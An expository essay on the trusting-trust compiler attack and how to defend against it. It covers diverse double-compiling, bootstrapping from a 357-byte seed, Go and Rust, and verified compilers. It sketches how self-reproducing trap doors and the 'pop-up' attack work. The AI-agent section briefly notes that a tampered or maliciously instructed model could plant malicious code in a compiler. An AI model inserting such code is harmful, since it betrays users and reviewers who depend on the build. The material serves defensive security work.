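Wheeler considers the matching trap door one of an attacker's best options, but very demanding. The attacker usually does not know which compiler the tester will choose, so must alter many in advance. Each must preserve its own trap door and recognise all the others. With five compilers, there are 25 combinations of compiler and source to recognise, and every new release could break some of them. In computer security the attacker usually has the advantage of needing only one weak point. Wheeler argues that DDC reverses this, because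 the tester needs only one compiler that the attacker missed.

That argument is convincing if the tester can choose from many unrelated compilers. It is weaker for a language that has only one or two compilers, or whose compilers all share an ancestor. Wheeler's remedy is to write another compiler, which takes work but is feasible because the new compiler only has to translate one program.

### The dispute over "fully"

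The dissertation's title describes DDC as "fully" countering the trusting trust attack, which seems hard to reconcile with a list of ways to defeat the test. Wheeler defends the word on his web page. He argues that the fundamental problem was the lack of a practical way to check whether a compiler binary corresponded to its source, rather than trust in others, which nobody can avoid. Because DDC provides such a check, he considers that problem fully solved.

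He also explains, more modestly, that he needed a title to distinguish the dissertation from the 2005 paper, whose method could not be used on compilers with a different parent. The dissertation covers both kinds of compiler, so its treatment is full in that sense. He adds that he could not change the title now even if he wanted to.

The word "fully" in the dissertation's title fairly describes the range of compilers that the method can handle in principle, but it overstates the certainty of the result, because every real test depends on a judgement about the trusted compiler and its environment. Wheeler states that limitation clearly in the dissertation, so the disagreement is mainly about the title. In practice, the tester also needs the source of both the compiler and its parent, and another compiler that can handle the parent's source. Hardware is much harder to compare than files.

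### Reading the source after a pass

A successful test shows that a compiler corresponds to its source, but the source may be malicious, so somebody still has to review it. Wheeler writes that DDC "turns an intractable challenge into a normal review process."

The reviewer also has to read the parent's source because of Wheeler's "pop-up" attack, in which the attacker can change a compiler's source code but not its binaries. The attacker adds a self-reproducing trap door to the source of version 2 and removes it from the source of version 3. The developers build version 3 with version 2, so the binary of version 3 contains the trap door although its source is clean.

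Now someone tests version 3, using the source of version 2 as sP. The trusted compiler faithfully translates the malicious source, so stage1 inserts the trap door into stage2, which then matches the altered binary. Proof 1 does not apply, because it assumes that sP describes a compiler that accurately translates sA. The tester can discover that this assumption is false by reading the source of version 2, but not by reading only version 3. Wheeler's safest remedy is to run DDC on every release before using it to compile anything. Someone still has to read the source of each version, or every change between versions.

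Even a careful reader can miss code written to look innocent. The Underhanded C Contest invites programmers to write such code. Wheeler suggests automatically reformatting the source before reading it, which exposes tricks such as instructions that look like comments or sit far off the edge of the screen. Tools can also flag confusing constructs, such as the misleading `=` in the 2003 attempt to backdoor the Linux kernel.

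A match also applies only to the two files the tester compared. Another binary with the same name and version number could still contain a trap door. Wheeler therefore recommends publishing cryptographic hashes of the binary and the source along with the result, so other users can check whether they have the same files.

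## Diverse double-compiling applied to real compilers

Wheeler's proofs establish what a match means, but a tester must first get a match from a real compiler. Before his 2005 paper, there was no public evidence that anybody had tried. In a 2004 discussion on GCC's mailing list, one participant wrote, "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it." Wheeler went on to test four compilers.

| Compiler under test | Trusted compiler | First result | Final result |
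|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny C Compiler 0.9.22 | GCC 3.4.3 | Mismatch, caused by two defects in the compiler | Match, after two small changes to the source |
| Small Lisp compiler | CLISP | Match | Match |
| Same Lisp compiler with a trap door | CLISP | Mismatch | Correct alarm |
| GCC 3.0.4 (C compiler only) | Intel's icc 11.0 | Mismatch, caused by GCC's build process | Match, after a corrected build |

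Wheeler gives no run times for these tests. The cost he does describe is the work of finding out why two files differed.

### The Tiny C Compiler

Fabrice Bellard's Tiny C Compiler, or tcc, grew out of a program he wrote to win a contest for obscure C code. Wheeler chose it for the 2005 demonstration because it was small and fast, and other compilers could easily compile it. He built version 0.9.20 with GCC and used tcc to build its later versions, up to 0.9.22. He then took the position of a user who had only the binary and source code of 0.9.22 and wanted to know whether the binary matched the source.

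The binary could regenerate itself, but the DDC result didn't match it. Wheeler eventually traced the mismatch to two defects.

One concerned small constants. Some instructions on a PC processor can hold a constant in one byte if it lies between -128 and 127, and otherwise need four. To choose, tcc cuts the constant down to its last byte and checks whether the value has changed. For example, -36 is `ffffffdc` in 32-bit hexadecimal, and its last byte is `dc`. Under the rules of C, the program should read `dc` as a negative number and expand it back to `ffffffdc` before comparing. The values then match, so one byte is enough.

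When tcc compiled this check, it left out the expansion. A copy of tcc built by tcc therefore compared `ffffffdc` with `000000dc` and chose the long form, while a copy built by GCC made the comparison correctly and chose the short form. Both forms do the same thing, but the short one takes three bytes and the long one six. Wheeler found out only afterwards that tcc's to-do list mentioned the defect.

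The other difference came from the constant 0.0. tcc stores `long double` numbers in 12 bytes but uses only 10, and its source never sets the remaining two. The tcc that GCC built wrote 11 zero bytes followed by `c9`, while the tcc that tcc built wrote 12 zero bytes. The unused bytes don't affect the constant's value, but a difference in them makes a bit-for-bit comparison fail.

Wheeler changed the source to avoid both problems, and the files then matched. For the unmodified 0.9.22, he treated his repaired version as the older one and the original as its successor. He read the changes between them and saw nothing malicious. Starting with the repaired compiler, he then compiled the original source repeatedly, using each resulting compiler for the next round, until the output stopped changing. This gave him the correct binary for the original source.

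The demonstration shows that a tester can carry out DDC, but it would have been weak evidence about a suspect copy of tcc, because GCC 3.4.3 was both the trusted compiler and the ancestor of the binary under test. If that GCC had put a self-reproducing trap door into tcc, it could have done so again during the test, and the files would still have matched.

### A trap door in a Lisp compiler

A member of Wheeler's dissertation committee asked him to try DDC on a malicious compiler. Wolfgang Goerigk, who studied how to prove compilers correct, had already written a suitable pair for a small form of Lisp, one honest and one with a trap door. Both produced the same code for a program that calculated factorials. Each also reproduced itself from the honest compiler's source, so a regeneration check could not distinguish them. When they compiled a `login` program that only returned the message "This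 is the correct login", the honest compiler translated it faithfully and the other changed "correct" to "incorrect".

Wheeler adapted both compilers to Common Lisp, a widely supported version of the language, and used CLISP as the trusted compiler. The DDC result matched the honest binary but not the altered one. A line-by-line comparison showed that the altered binary was 269 lines longer. The extra lines included a test for the `login` program, which, as Wheeler remarks, no compiler should be looking for.

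The extra lines also show how the trap door copied itself. It stored its own text with the number 2000 as a placeholder wherever the text itself belonged, and calculated that number as 1999 + 1 so that "2000" did not appear anywhere else. Thompson had written the percent sign as a numeric code for the same reason.

This is the only one of the four tests that applied DDC to a compiler with a real trap door, and the result matched the theory's prediction. The diagnosis was unusually easy because Goerigk's compilers produced code for a simulated machine, and that code can be printed as text with the function names still in it. An investigator comparing two versions of a large C compiler would have to work out what unlabelled machine instructions were for.

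### GCC

GCC was a much harder test because of its size and complicated build process. Wheeler's colleague Aaron Hatcher first tried to reproduce the GCC binaries in Fedora, a Linux distribution. But Fedora had not recorded everything that went into the binaries, and some of them depended on software that it did not distribute. Jakub Jelinek of Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, tried to supply the missing details, but the attempts still failed.

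Wheeler explains that distributions usually update and test one package at a time. Packages in the same release may therefore have been compiled with different compiler versions, including some that nobody outside the project received. Without the exact parent compiler, a tester can't carry out DDC.

Wheeler therefore built a new GCC binary from the public source and tested that. The test showed that DDC could handle a compiler of GCC's size, but it provided no evidence about the binaries Fedora's users were running.

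Wheeler chose Intel's icc as the trusted compiler, partly because Intel would have risked a serious copyright case if it had copied much of GCC's code into a proprietary product. Intel was also a separate organisation, so an attacker would have had to get into both organisations. But icc could not easily compile GCC 3.4.4, 4.0.4 or 4.1.2, and Fedora's GCC 4.3 could not compile GCC 3.1.1. He settled on GCC 3.0.4, which both compilers could compile. He tested only the C compiler and assumed that the assembler, linker, C library and operating system were clean.

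Three things then got in the way:

- GCC wrote the name of the build directory into its binaries. Wheeler had to use the same directory name, `/home/dwheeler/thesis/work`, throughout.
- The build script called the Unix program `tail` in an old form that newer versions misread as a request for a file named `+16c`. Wheeler restored the old behaviour with a setting.
- GCC did not fully rebuild itself, although its documentation said it did.

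The last problem took the longest to find. The build process should have recompiled libiberty, a library included with GCC, at each stage. But the build program reused the compiled library because it was newer than its source. The finished compiler therefore combined code from the newly built GCC with library code from the compiler that had started the build. That compiler was Fedora's GCC for the binary under test and icc for the DDC build, so the two results could not match. GCC's documentation contained a hint that libiberty was "only" built twice, but its importance was not obvious until the cause was known.

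Once Wheeler forced the build to recompile libiberty, all seven files that made up the compiler matched. The largest, the C compiler proper, was 6,247,750 bytes long.

### The price of a mismatch

No mismatch in the tcc and GCC tests came from a trap door, but DDC did expose a wrong translation, two uninitialized bytes and a build process that did not match its documentation. The tester has to investigate each mismatch.

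Wheeler accepts in principle that harmless differences between the files can be allowed, but warns that it can be extremely difficult to show that a difference is harmless when an adversary may have put it there. He recommends the safer approach of making the files identical first, as he did with tcc, and then reviewing every step from that point to the version of interest. A tester can then check an explanation for a mismatch by removing the supposed cause and seeing whether the files match.

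The Reproducible Builds project has made the search easier with diffoscope, a program that examines the differences between files. Wheeler writes that he wishes he had had it. Two common Linux tools can still interfere with a test. Ccache saves the results of earlier compilations and may supply an old result when the tester needs a new one. Prelink edits installed binaries to make them start faster, so the tester has to copy them before prelink runs.

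### Tests by other people

The best-known application of DDC since Wheeler's own is to GNU Mes, a small C compiler and Scheme interpreter used as an early step in building a whole system from source. Developers compiled Mes on three Linux distributions (Guix, Nix and Debian) with three major versions of GCC and got identical binaries. They later got the same result with tcc. Wheeler believes the Mes work was the first publicly acknowledged use of DDC on a binary apart from his own.

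He also points out that the tests were closely related. The three distributions all used GCC, the Linux kernel and the same C library, though in different versions. If an attacker had altered an early GCC, all three later versions could have inherited the trap door. Thompson's compiler added text to a program as it read the file, and in principle an altered routine in the shared library could do the same for any compiler that used it to read files. The tcc test helps with the risk of an inherited trap door, provided that no altered GCC built that copy of tcc, but it may not help with an altered library. Wheeler calls the details of the tcc test sketchy.

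Other work has come mostly from students. In *Improving Trust in Software through Diverse Double-Compiling and Reproducible Builds*, Skrimstad (2018) built a self-reproducing trap door for the Go compiler, five years before Cox published his. The trap door could infect a new compiler compiled from clean source, and the thesis discusses how DDC can detect such an attack. Niklas Rosencrantz's 2023 thesis, *Diverse Double-Compiling to Harden Cryptocurrency Software*, implements both an attack and the defence. Its example is a hypothetical theft of bitcoin, which gives an attacker a financial motive for altering a compiler. *DDC4j*, an undated poster by Nyberg and Lundell, applies the method to javac, the usual Java compiler.

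These projects show that people other than Wheeler can build the attack and work with the defence. Routine checking of the compilers most programmers use would require testing every new release, which these projects don't do.

### Removing the innocent differences

Reproducible builds help with DDC because they remove many differences unrelated to a trap door. Wheeler calls them a precondition for applying DDC.

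Timestamps are a simple example. tcc keeps its support library in an archive, and the archive format records when each part was compiled, so two archives made a minute apart will differ. Wheeler got around this by comparing the compiled code before a trusted program packed it into the archive. A tester can also give every build the same time, or the compiler's developers can leave the time out of the archive.

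Directory names need similar treatment. A tester who doesn't know the original name can sometimes find it where the binaries differ, but it is better if the compiler leaves the name out. Wheeler recommends keeping such details in a separate file that no later build reads.

Differences in ordering, like those that memory addresses caused in some versions of javac, are often harder to see. The compiler's developers have to sort the output or otherwise make its order consistent.

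The Reproducible Builds project has worked on such problems throughout Debian, whose thousands of packages include compilers. The Go developers have done the same for their own compiler and tools. According to *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, they also published programs that let anyone rebuild the Go tools and check the official files. They used these programs to verify one version of Go in Ubuntu without running Ubuntu.

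A stronger test is possible for Go because the Go 1.4 compiler was written in C. A tester can compile it with GCC, build each later version in turn, and then repeat the process starting with an unrelated C compiler. If both chains produce the official binary, this is in effect a DDC test with two trusted compilers.

### A thousand rebuilds with one compiler

Suppose an attacker has altered a distribution's compiler binary so that it inserts a backdoor into the login program. A thousand volunteers rebuild that program from the distribution's source code to check the official file. To reproduce the file, they all install the official build environment, which includes the altered compiler. Each gets the same backdoored program, and all thousand report that the official file is correct.

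Rebuilding the compiler from clean source doesn't remove a trap door like Thompson's, because the compromised compiler inserts it into the new one. If a thousand volunteers get matching rebuilds, that is good evidence that nobody has replaced the file on the download server, but it doesn't show whether the compiler they all used has a trap door.

One person with an independent compiler could discover the attack by running DDC. A group that others trust could do this once and publish the hashes, so the volunteers would not all have to repeat it. With that evidence about the compiler, the volunteers could then show that other programs match their source by rebuilding them.

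### Where there is only one compiler

Diverse double-compiling depends on a second compiler that can compile the parent's source code. C has many compilers, but a less common language may have only one. Even when a language has several, the parent's source may rely on features that only one of them supports, as icc's trouble with GCC shows.

If an existing compiler can't compile the source, Wheeler suggests adding the missing features to that compiler or rewriting the troublesome parts of the source. For tcc, he changed the source, removing some optional markings that GCC 3.4.3 rejected. Failing that, somebody can write a new compiler just for the test. Developers can make this easier by writing their compiler in a simple, well-documented part of its language. Wheeler also worries that legal barriers, especially software patents, could prevent people from writing or distributing a second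 compiler.

### Compilers written by AI agents

AI systems may make it much easier to write a second compiler for DDC. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic described a C compiler built by a group of agents, which are AI systems that write and test code over many steps, based on its model Claude. Such a compiler can be useful in DDC even if it isn't good enough for everyday use.

The trusted compiler must translate the parent's source accurately. Passing general C tests would not guarantee this, since icc was an established commercial compiler and still failed on several versions of GCC. Current versions of GCC need a C++ compiler, so a C compiler could not test them directly. The tester would have to build GCC 4.7 first and then build newer versions in turn. The whole chain would serve as the trusted compiler, and somebody would still have to review the source at each step.

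Ordinary mistakes in an AI-written compiler would be less dangerous in diverse double-compiling than in normal use. If the compiler mistranslated GCC, the test would probably end in a crash or a mismatch, and the tester would mainly lose time.

Deliberate interference is a more serious concern, so the tester would need to know how the agents' source code was compiled. An altered GCC, or a compiler descended from one, could have inserted a trap door into the new compiler that is absent from its source. Such an attack would be difficult to plan in advance, but Wheeler notes that it might still work by targeting, for example, the routines for reading and writing files, which almost any compiler will use. If the new compiler also relied on GCC's assembler and linker, the test would not be independent of those tools.

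The agents themselves could also put malicious code in the source, either because an attacker had tampered with the model or because someone had given it malicious instructions. But a reviewer can read that source, and a compiler written for a single test could be short enough to make this practical. Ten compilers from the same model would add less protection than ten independent ones, since anyone who controlled the model could influence them all. Compilers from different models, written in different languages and built with unrelated tools, would be better evidence.

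The savings would be greatest for languages that have only one compiler. For GCC, Wheeler already had icc, and most of the difficulty he describes came from missing build records and unexplained mismatches. Agents might help trace those too. The tester would not have to trust an agent's explanation of a mismatch, because a correct repair makes the files match and a person can read the repair.

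## Building a compiler from a seed small enough to read

Developers can replace a compiler binary that nobody can explain, rather than test it, by building a new one from a binary short enough to check by hand. The bootstrap seed is the binary that a chain of builds starts from and that people have to accept without building it from source. GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, used to start from about 250 MB of prebuilt binaries, including GCC, a shell and the C library. The Guix project describes even inspecting these as "next to impossible".

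Guix's developers reduced the seed in three rounds. They first halved it by replacing GCC, the C library and related tools with GNU Mes, then halved it again by removing the shell and command-line utilities. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) announced the third reduction. More than 22,000 packages are now built up from a 357-byte program, although a much larger program still runs the first builds.

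### From hexadecimal digits to C

The 357-byte program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, writes the byte that each pair stands for, and ignores comments. Its own source is 714 digits with comments explaining them. In the line `58 # POP_EAX`, for example, `58` is the machine instruction and the rest is a comment.

A person can print hex0's source and binary and compare them digit by digit, which is why Guix counts the seed as source. The standard Unix tools `sed` and `xxd` can also do what hex0 does. Frans Faase, who checks this kind of bootstrap independently, wrote a third version in Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands. He reports in *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap* that it turned hex0's source into exactly the same file.

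Writing in hex0 is tedious because the programmer has to calculate the distance of every jump. The instruction `74 14` means "if the two values were equal, skip 20 bytes", and anyone who inserts an instruction between the jump and its target has to change the `14`. The next few programs, from a project called stage0, remove this kind of work. In hex2 the programmer can write `74 !loop_options_done`, and hex2 calculates the distance. M0, a simple assembler, also lets the programmer write `je` instead of `74`.

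The table follows the chain of live-bootstrap, a project that builds a complete Linux system this way. *parts.rst*, by Askayo, Štikonas and colleagues, describes each step. Guix uses the same programs as far as tcc, the Tiny C Compiler that Wheeler tested.

| Program | Source | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 | Hexadecimal, 357 bytes once compiled | Machine code with comments |
| hex1 | hex0 | Labels of one character |
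| hex2 | hex1 | Labels of any length |
| M0 | hex2 | Names for instructions |
| cc_x86 | M0 assembly | A small part of C |
| M2-Planet | That part of C | A larger part of C |
| Mes | Simple C, about 5,000 lines | Programs in the language Scheme |
| MesCC | Scheme | Enough C to compile a patched tcc |
| tcc 0.9.26 and 0.9.27 | C, with 27 patches to 0.9.26 | Old releases of GNU software |
| GCC 4.0.4 | C | A full C compiler |
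| GCC 4.7.4 | C | C++ |
| GCC 10.4 and 13.1 | C++ | Current software |

Guix goes from tcc to GCC 2.95.3 and then, after several more steps, to GCC 4.9.4. Builders need a GCC release from before version 4.8 because that version, released in 2013, was the first to require a C++ compiler. Reiche (2024), in *Maintaining GCC 4.7*, calls 4.7 a stepping stone to C++ and then to languages such as Rust and Java. Without these old releases, somebody would have to write a new C++ compiler in C.

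Such a chain doesn't start from an existing compiler binary that could pass on a trap door like Thompson's. The builders compile tcc with itself several times, but they built the first copy with MesCC, which they can trace back to the 714 digits. A backdoor could then be only in the source code or in whatever else runs during the build.

### The programs that run the first step

Guix runs its first builds with a binary of Guile, another Scheme interpreter. The binary is 25 MiB, about 73,000 times the size of the seed. An altered Guile could, for example, replace the output of hex0 with a different file, and reading hex0 would not reveal this. Guix's developers acknowledge the problem and have been trying to remove the dependency. *GNU Mes 0.27 released* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2024) still listed part of that work as a future task.

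Guile needs an operating system kernel, which somebody also compiled. The kernel handles every file the build reads or writes, so an altered kernel could interfere in the same way.

live-bootstrap avoids both by starting with builder-hex0, a minimal kernel written in hex0. The machine starts a very small binary from its disk. This reads the source of a larger kernel, compiles it and runs it. The larger kernel has its own shell and hex0 compiler, which is enough to build everything up to tcc. The builders then use tcc to compile Fiwix, a simple imitation of Linux 2.0. Fiwix runs the build until GCC 4.0.4 has compiled Linux 4.14, which takes over from there.

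| Starting point | What has to be trusted besides the source and the processor |
|---|---|
| Guix, originally | About 250 MB of binaries, a kernel and firmware |
| Guix since 2023 | The 357-byte seed, the 25 MiB Guile binary, a kernel and firmware |
| live-bootstrap with builder-hex0 | Small seeds, firmware and the computer that prepares the disk |

Firmware, such as UEFI or BIOS, is the software that starts a computer before any kernel runs. In *Practicalities*, anton (2024), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, suggested using coreboot, a free replacement that works on some hardware. But coreboot also has to be built in a trusted way.

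The preparation poses a risk because somebody needs another computer to download the source files and write them to a disk, and live-bootstrap calls this "a currently unsolved problem". If that computer adds malicious text to a source file, the chain will compile it. The builders can reduce the risk by preparing disks on several unrelated computers and comparing the files, which is much easier than comparing the behaviour of running kernels.

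So far the full chain works only on ordinary PC processors. The stage0 programs also exist for ARM and RISC-V, and Guix expected in 2023 that both would be "joining soon", but a year later Nieuwenhuizen still listed them as future work. GCC 2.95.3 does not support RISC-V, and according to Guix, the first GCC release that does needs a C++ compiler to build. Ekaitz Zarraga therefore added RISC-V support to GCC 4.6.5. For live-bootstrap, another obstacle is the kernel between builder-hex0 and Linux, which a developer in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) called "a hard wall" for the other processors.

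### How much somebody still has to read

Reading hex0 is a small part of checking the compiler. Even if the seed is clean, a trap door in the source code of any later program could spread to everything built afterwards. An attacker could, for instance, use one of the patches to tcc for Wheeler's "pop-up" attack.

live-bootstrap has more than 150 steps before GCC 10.4. Many of them are there because source packages often contain files that another program generated. The shell Bash, for example, comes with C code that the parser generator Bison produced. Such code is technically text, but people rarely review it, and a backdoor could hide there almost as well as in a binary. The developers of live-bootstrap delete generated files and produce them again. For Perl, this meant starting with version 5.000, which has the fewest such files, and building six later versions in turn. Python took eight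 versions.

Old source code has the advantage that somebody who tampered with GCC 2.95.3 when it was new would have had trouble writing a trap door that recognised GCC 13. A reviewer can also compare old releases with copies that other people have kept for years. Recent patches deserve the most attention because their authors know exactly which compilers will be built next.

Computing time is a smaller problem. In June 2026, a developer presented shpack, which builds GCC 4.7 from a few hundred bytes of seeds, and another reported in Guix's chat that the build took just under two minutes. Even so, few projects outside complete operating systems are likely to start from a seed for every build. Reproducible Builds warns that including the tools can mean adding ten or more times a project's own code. If one group builds from the seed for everyone, the others depend on that group unless somebody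 repeats the build.

### Starting from a shell

Laurent Huberdeau's master's thesis, *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell* (2026), takes a different approach. POSIX is a standard that defines, among other things, the shell, the program that runs typed commands on Unix-like systems. Huberdeau's compiler, pnut, can translate C into shell scripts. Because it is written in C, it can also translate itself, so he can distribute it as a script that people can read. According to udem-dlteam's *Releases*, version 1.0 had 6,226 lines. The chain then continues as follows:

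1. The script translates a more capable C compiler, pnut-exe, into a second shell script.
2. The second script compiles pnut-exe again, this time into machine code.
3. This much faster program compiles tcc.
4. tcc compiles GCC.

With Pnut, people no longer have to read the hexadecimal and assembly stages, but they do have to trust a shell. Bash is not a small seed. It comes after tcc in live-bootstrap and is the most complex program in the chain up to that point. Huberdeau's answer is to run the same scripts in several shells, such as Bash, ksh, dash and zsh, and compare the results. This applies the idea behind DDC to shells instead of compilers.

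The comparison is strong evidence against a backdoor in one shell, but weaker evidence against a backdoor in the compiler or C library that a distribution used to build all its shells. The comparison of Mes across three distributions has the same limitation. Shells from unrelated systems would be better.

One version of the script includes the original C code in its comments, so a user can extract that code, compile it with the script and check that the output is the same script. udem-dlteam's *Pnut* presents this as confirmation that the C code and the script match. The check alone doesn't prove that, because a script with a self-reproducing trap door could also pass. But the attacker would have to leave the extra code in the script, which people are meant to read.

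Huberdeau reported in February 2026 that pnut could build tcc for 32-bit Linux, and he was still packaging the process so others could repeat it. He has also proposed using pnut in live-bootstrap, where M2-Planet could compile it. Then pnut could build tcc in place of Mes, and nobody would have to trust an existing shell.

### Go and Rust

Go's developers build each release with an earlier one, in a chain that starts with a C program. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* claims that this leaves no place for a binary-only backdoor to hide. In *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson*, Nieuwenhuizen (2023) found it "puzzling" that the post did not mention the Guix bootstrap.

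That omission matters because a trap door can still hide in the C compiler that builds Go 1.4. Suppose an attacker alters a copy of GCC today. The source of every Go release so far is public, so the attacker can write a trap door that recognises each version in the chain. GCC inserts it into Go 1.4, Go 1.4 inserts it into Go 1.17, and so on up to the current release. All the source is clean, and no compiler needs to compile its own source. The attack would be difficult, and repeating the chain with an unrelated C compiler would expose it. Cox's claim holds if the first C compiler is clean, which a builder can ensure by making that compiler from a small seed.

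Rust shows that building each compiler release with an earlier one does not remove the reliance on an existing binary. Its compiler, rustc, is written in Rust, and its developers normally build each version with the one before. The first Rust compiler was written in OCaml, whose compiler is also self-hosting. Retracing the whole history would mean building a long series of early development versions, most of which nobody has used for years. In practice, people who build rustc start by downloading an existing binary.

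John Hodge's mrustc, a separate Rust compiler written in C++, provides a shortcut. It translates Rust into C and can compile certain versions of rustc, such as 1.54, and a builder can then use each release to compile the next. Because GCC can compile mrustc, this connects Rust to the chain that begins with hex0. But Rust has a new release every six weeks, so the chain grows by eight or nine builds a year unless somebody updates mrustc to handle a newer version.

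mrustc leaves out many of the checks that make Rust useful to programmers, including the analysis that rejects unsafe uses of memory. This makes it a poor compiler for everyday work, but it only has to translate a rustc release that has already passed those checks. Wheeler made the same point about the trusted compiler in DDC.

### Using a small seed with diverse double-compiling

The hardest question in DDC is why anyone should trust the second compiler. A compiler built from a readable seed is a good candidate, because a tester can explain where every part of it came from. If the DDC output matches the official binary, everyone can keep using that binary without repeating the whole build from the seed.

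DDC can also check the chain. One group could build a GCC release from Guix's seed and Guile binary, while another built the same release from builder-hex0. Each group would then use its copy to compile that release's source again. A backdoor that came from the Guile binary alone would make the two recompiled copies differ.

The developers of Camlboot combined the two methods for OCaml. *Debootstrapping without Archeology* describes how they avoided archaeology, which here means finding and building a language's old compilers. They wrote an OCaml interpreter in a small subset of OCaml, and a compiler for that subset in another language. This let them run the source of the OCaml compiler without an existing OCaml binary. They then used DDC to compare the result with the standard OCaml 4.07 binary and found no trap door. The final version of Camlboot took about one person-month to write.

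## Proved compilers and the hardware beneath them

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) and small seeds both still require someone to read the compiler's source. A mathematical proof that the compiler translates correctly can replace much of that reading. But the proof is usually about the source, and Wolfgang Goerigk showed that a compiler's binary can contain a trap door even when its source has been proved correct. Wheeler later used Goerigk's Lisp compilers to test DDC.

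### What a compiler proof states

Würthinger (2006), in *Formal Compiler Verification with ACL2*, works through Goerigk's result with a very small compiler. It translates a simple form of Lisp into instructions for an imaginary machine that keeps its data in a stack. Take a function that adds one to its argument:

```lisp
(defun inc (a) (+ a 1))
```

The compiler turns the body into four instructions. If the argument is 4, they run as follows:

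| Instruction | Effect | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 4 |
| `PUSHV 0` | Copy the argument | 4, 4 |
| `PUSHC 1` | Add the constant 1 | 1, 4, 4 |
| `OPR +` | Replace the top two numbers with their sum | 5, 4 |
| `POP 1` | Remove the argument below the result | 5 |

To prove the compiler correct, one also needs an exact definition of what Lisp programs mean. Here an interpreter called `evaluate` provides it. Writing run(*m*, *x*) for what the machine returns when it executes code *m* on input *x*, the theorem is roughly:

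For every well-formed program *s* and input *x*, if run(compile(*s*), *x*) gives a result, it equals evaluate(*s*, *x*).

The "if" is there because a real machine can run out of memory. The theorem rules out wrong answers but does not guarantee an answer, so a compiler whose programs always crashed would satisfy it.

Würthinger used ACL2, a program that checks proofs and finds some of the steps itself. The proof took more than 100 smaller theorems and is more complex than the compiler. The thesis itself illustrates why software should do this checking. As printed, the compiler translates the "then" branch of every `if` twice and never translates the "else" branch. This is presumably a copying error, since the theorem would be false for the printed version, but a human reader can easily miss it.

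### Verified source and an altered binary

Goerigk's slides *Proving Preservation of Partial Correctness with ACL2* (Goerigk, 2000) divide the work of proving a compiler correct into three steps. The first is to prove that the translation rules preserve the meaning of programs, the second that the compiler's source follows those rules, and the third that the compiler's binary does what its source specifies. He found plenty of earlier work on the first two steps, but "virtually nothing, only demands" on the third.

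Suppose somebody has completed the first two steps for a compiler with source C. They still need an existing compiler, *m*0, to make the first binary. They then rebuild twice:

- *m*1 = *m*0(C)
- *m*2 = *m*1(C)
- *m*3 = *m*2(C)

If *m*2 and *m*3 are identical, the compiler has passed what Goerigk calls the strong bootstrap test. Suppose an attacker replaces *m*0 with M, a compiler like Thompson's that outputs itself when it compiles C and mistranslates `login`. All three binaries are then M, so the test passes. The proof about C is still valid, but it applies only to the compiler that C defines, and the machine is running M.

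*Compiler Verification Revisited* (Goerigk, 2000) uses ACL2, the kind of tool people use to verify compilers, to prove that Thompson's attack works even if someone has proved the compiler's source correct. Goerigk remarked that a program that carries out the attack was "surprisingly easy" to construct.

M mistranslates only two programs. Goerigk and Langmaack (2003), in *Will Informatics Be Able to Justify the Construction of Large Computer Based Systems?*, point out that one must be the compiler's own source, since otherwise rebuilding the compiler would produce a correct one. Testers therefore have an obvious program to try, but they would need to know the correct output in advance. Goerigk and Langmaack doubted that anyone had ever checked a compiler binary against a verified result in this way.

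The German project Verifix tried to complete the third step. Its members let ordinary, unverified compilers produce the binary, and people then compared the output with the translation rules by hand in case it contained mistakes. To make this manageable, the compiler went through several intermediate languages, changed little at each stage and did no optimisation. Dold, von Henke and colleagues (2002), in *A Mechanically Verified Compiling Specification for a Realistic Compiler*, report a machine-checked proof that the rules themselves are correct. The rules translate a subset of Lisp into binary code for the Transputer, a microprocessor.

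Goerigk and Langmaack saw no way to avoid some checking by hand, because a program that did the checking would itself need a trusted compiler. DDC takes less work for anyone who has a suitable second compiler. If the test's assumptions hold, a match shows that the binary corresponds to the proved source.

### CompCert

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and others developed for critical software. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) describes using the Coq proof assistant, renamed Rocq in 2025, both to write the compiler and to prove it correct. Leroy proved that if CompCert successfully compiles a C program that avoids undefined behaviour, the resulting assembly code behaves as the source specifies. Undefined behaviour results from operations, such as reading past the end of an array, for which the C standard allows any outcome.

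Nobody runs CompCert inside Coq, however. Coq converts the compiler into OCaml source code, a step known as extraction. The developers add some handwritten OCaml, and the OCaml compiler makes the executable. That compiler is self-hosting, so it could serve as *m*0 in Goerigk's argument. An altered OCaml binary that recognised CompCert's code could put a trap door in the executable without affecting the proof. The Camlboot developers' DDC test of OCaml 4.07 is therefore useful evidence for CompCert as well, provided that somebody builds CompCert with the tested binary.

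Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, list what else has to be right. CompCert has had bugs, including some that could produce wrong code without warning. One affected programs like this:

```c
char box[] = {7, 7};

int main(void) {
    char box[] = {7, 7, 7, 7, 7}, copy[sizeof(box)];
    return sizeof(copy);
}
```

Two arrays are named `box`. Under the C standard, `sizeof(box)` refers to the inner one, so the answer is 5, but CompCert used the outer one and got 2. CompCert can make such a mistake and still have a valid proof because unverified code does much of the translation from C source text to the formal object that the theorem is about.

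The proof checker can be wrong too. Monniaux and Boulmé cite a finding that about one critical bug a year has been discovered in Coq. One of them, involving types with more than 255 constructors, let users prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that CompCert's developers relied on such a bug by accident without anybody noticing. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out deliberate use by somebody who looked for these bugs in order to get a false proof accepted.

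The same reservation applies to their defence of OCaml. They doubt that producing machine code directly from a proof assistant is safer, because thousands of people use the OCaml compiler and would notice its faults, while only a few projects would test a specialised code generator. Wide use exposes ordinary bugs, but it would not expose a trap door that acts only when someone compiles CompCert.

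### CakeML

Wheeler wrote in 2005 that proofs extending to the binary were difficult to apply even to simple languages. Such a proof now exists for CakeML, a compiler for a substantial language in the ML family. In 2014 its developers first reported a version that compiled itself inside a proof assistant.

They wrote the compiler as a mathematical function in the logic of a proof assistant called HOL4. The argument then goes roughly like this:

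1. For every program *p*, the machine code compile(*p*) behaves as *p* specifies, unless it runs out of memory.
2. The program S, written in CakeML, computes the function compile.
3. HOL4 works out compile(S) one logical step at a time. The result is a theorem that compile(S) = B, where B is a particular sequence of bytes.
4. Therefore B computes the function compile.

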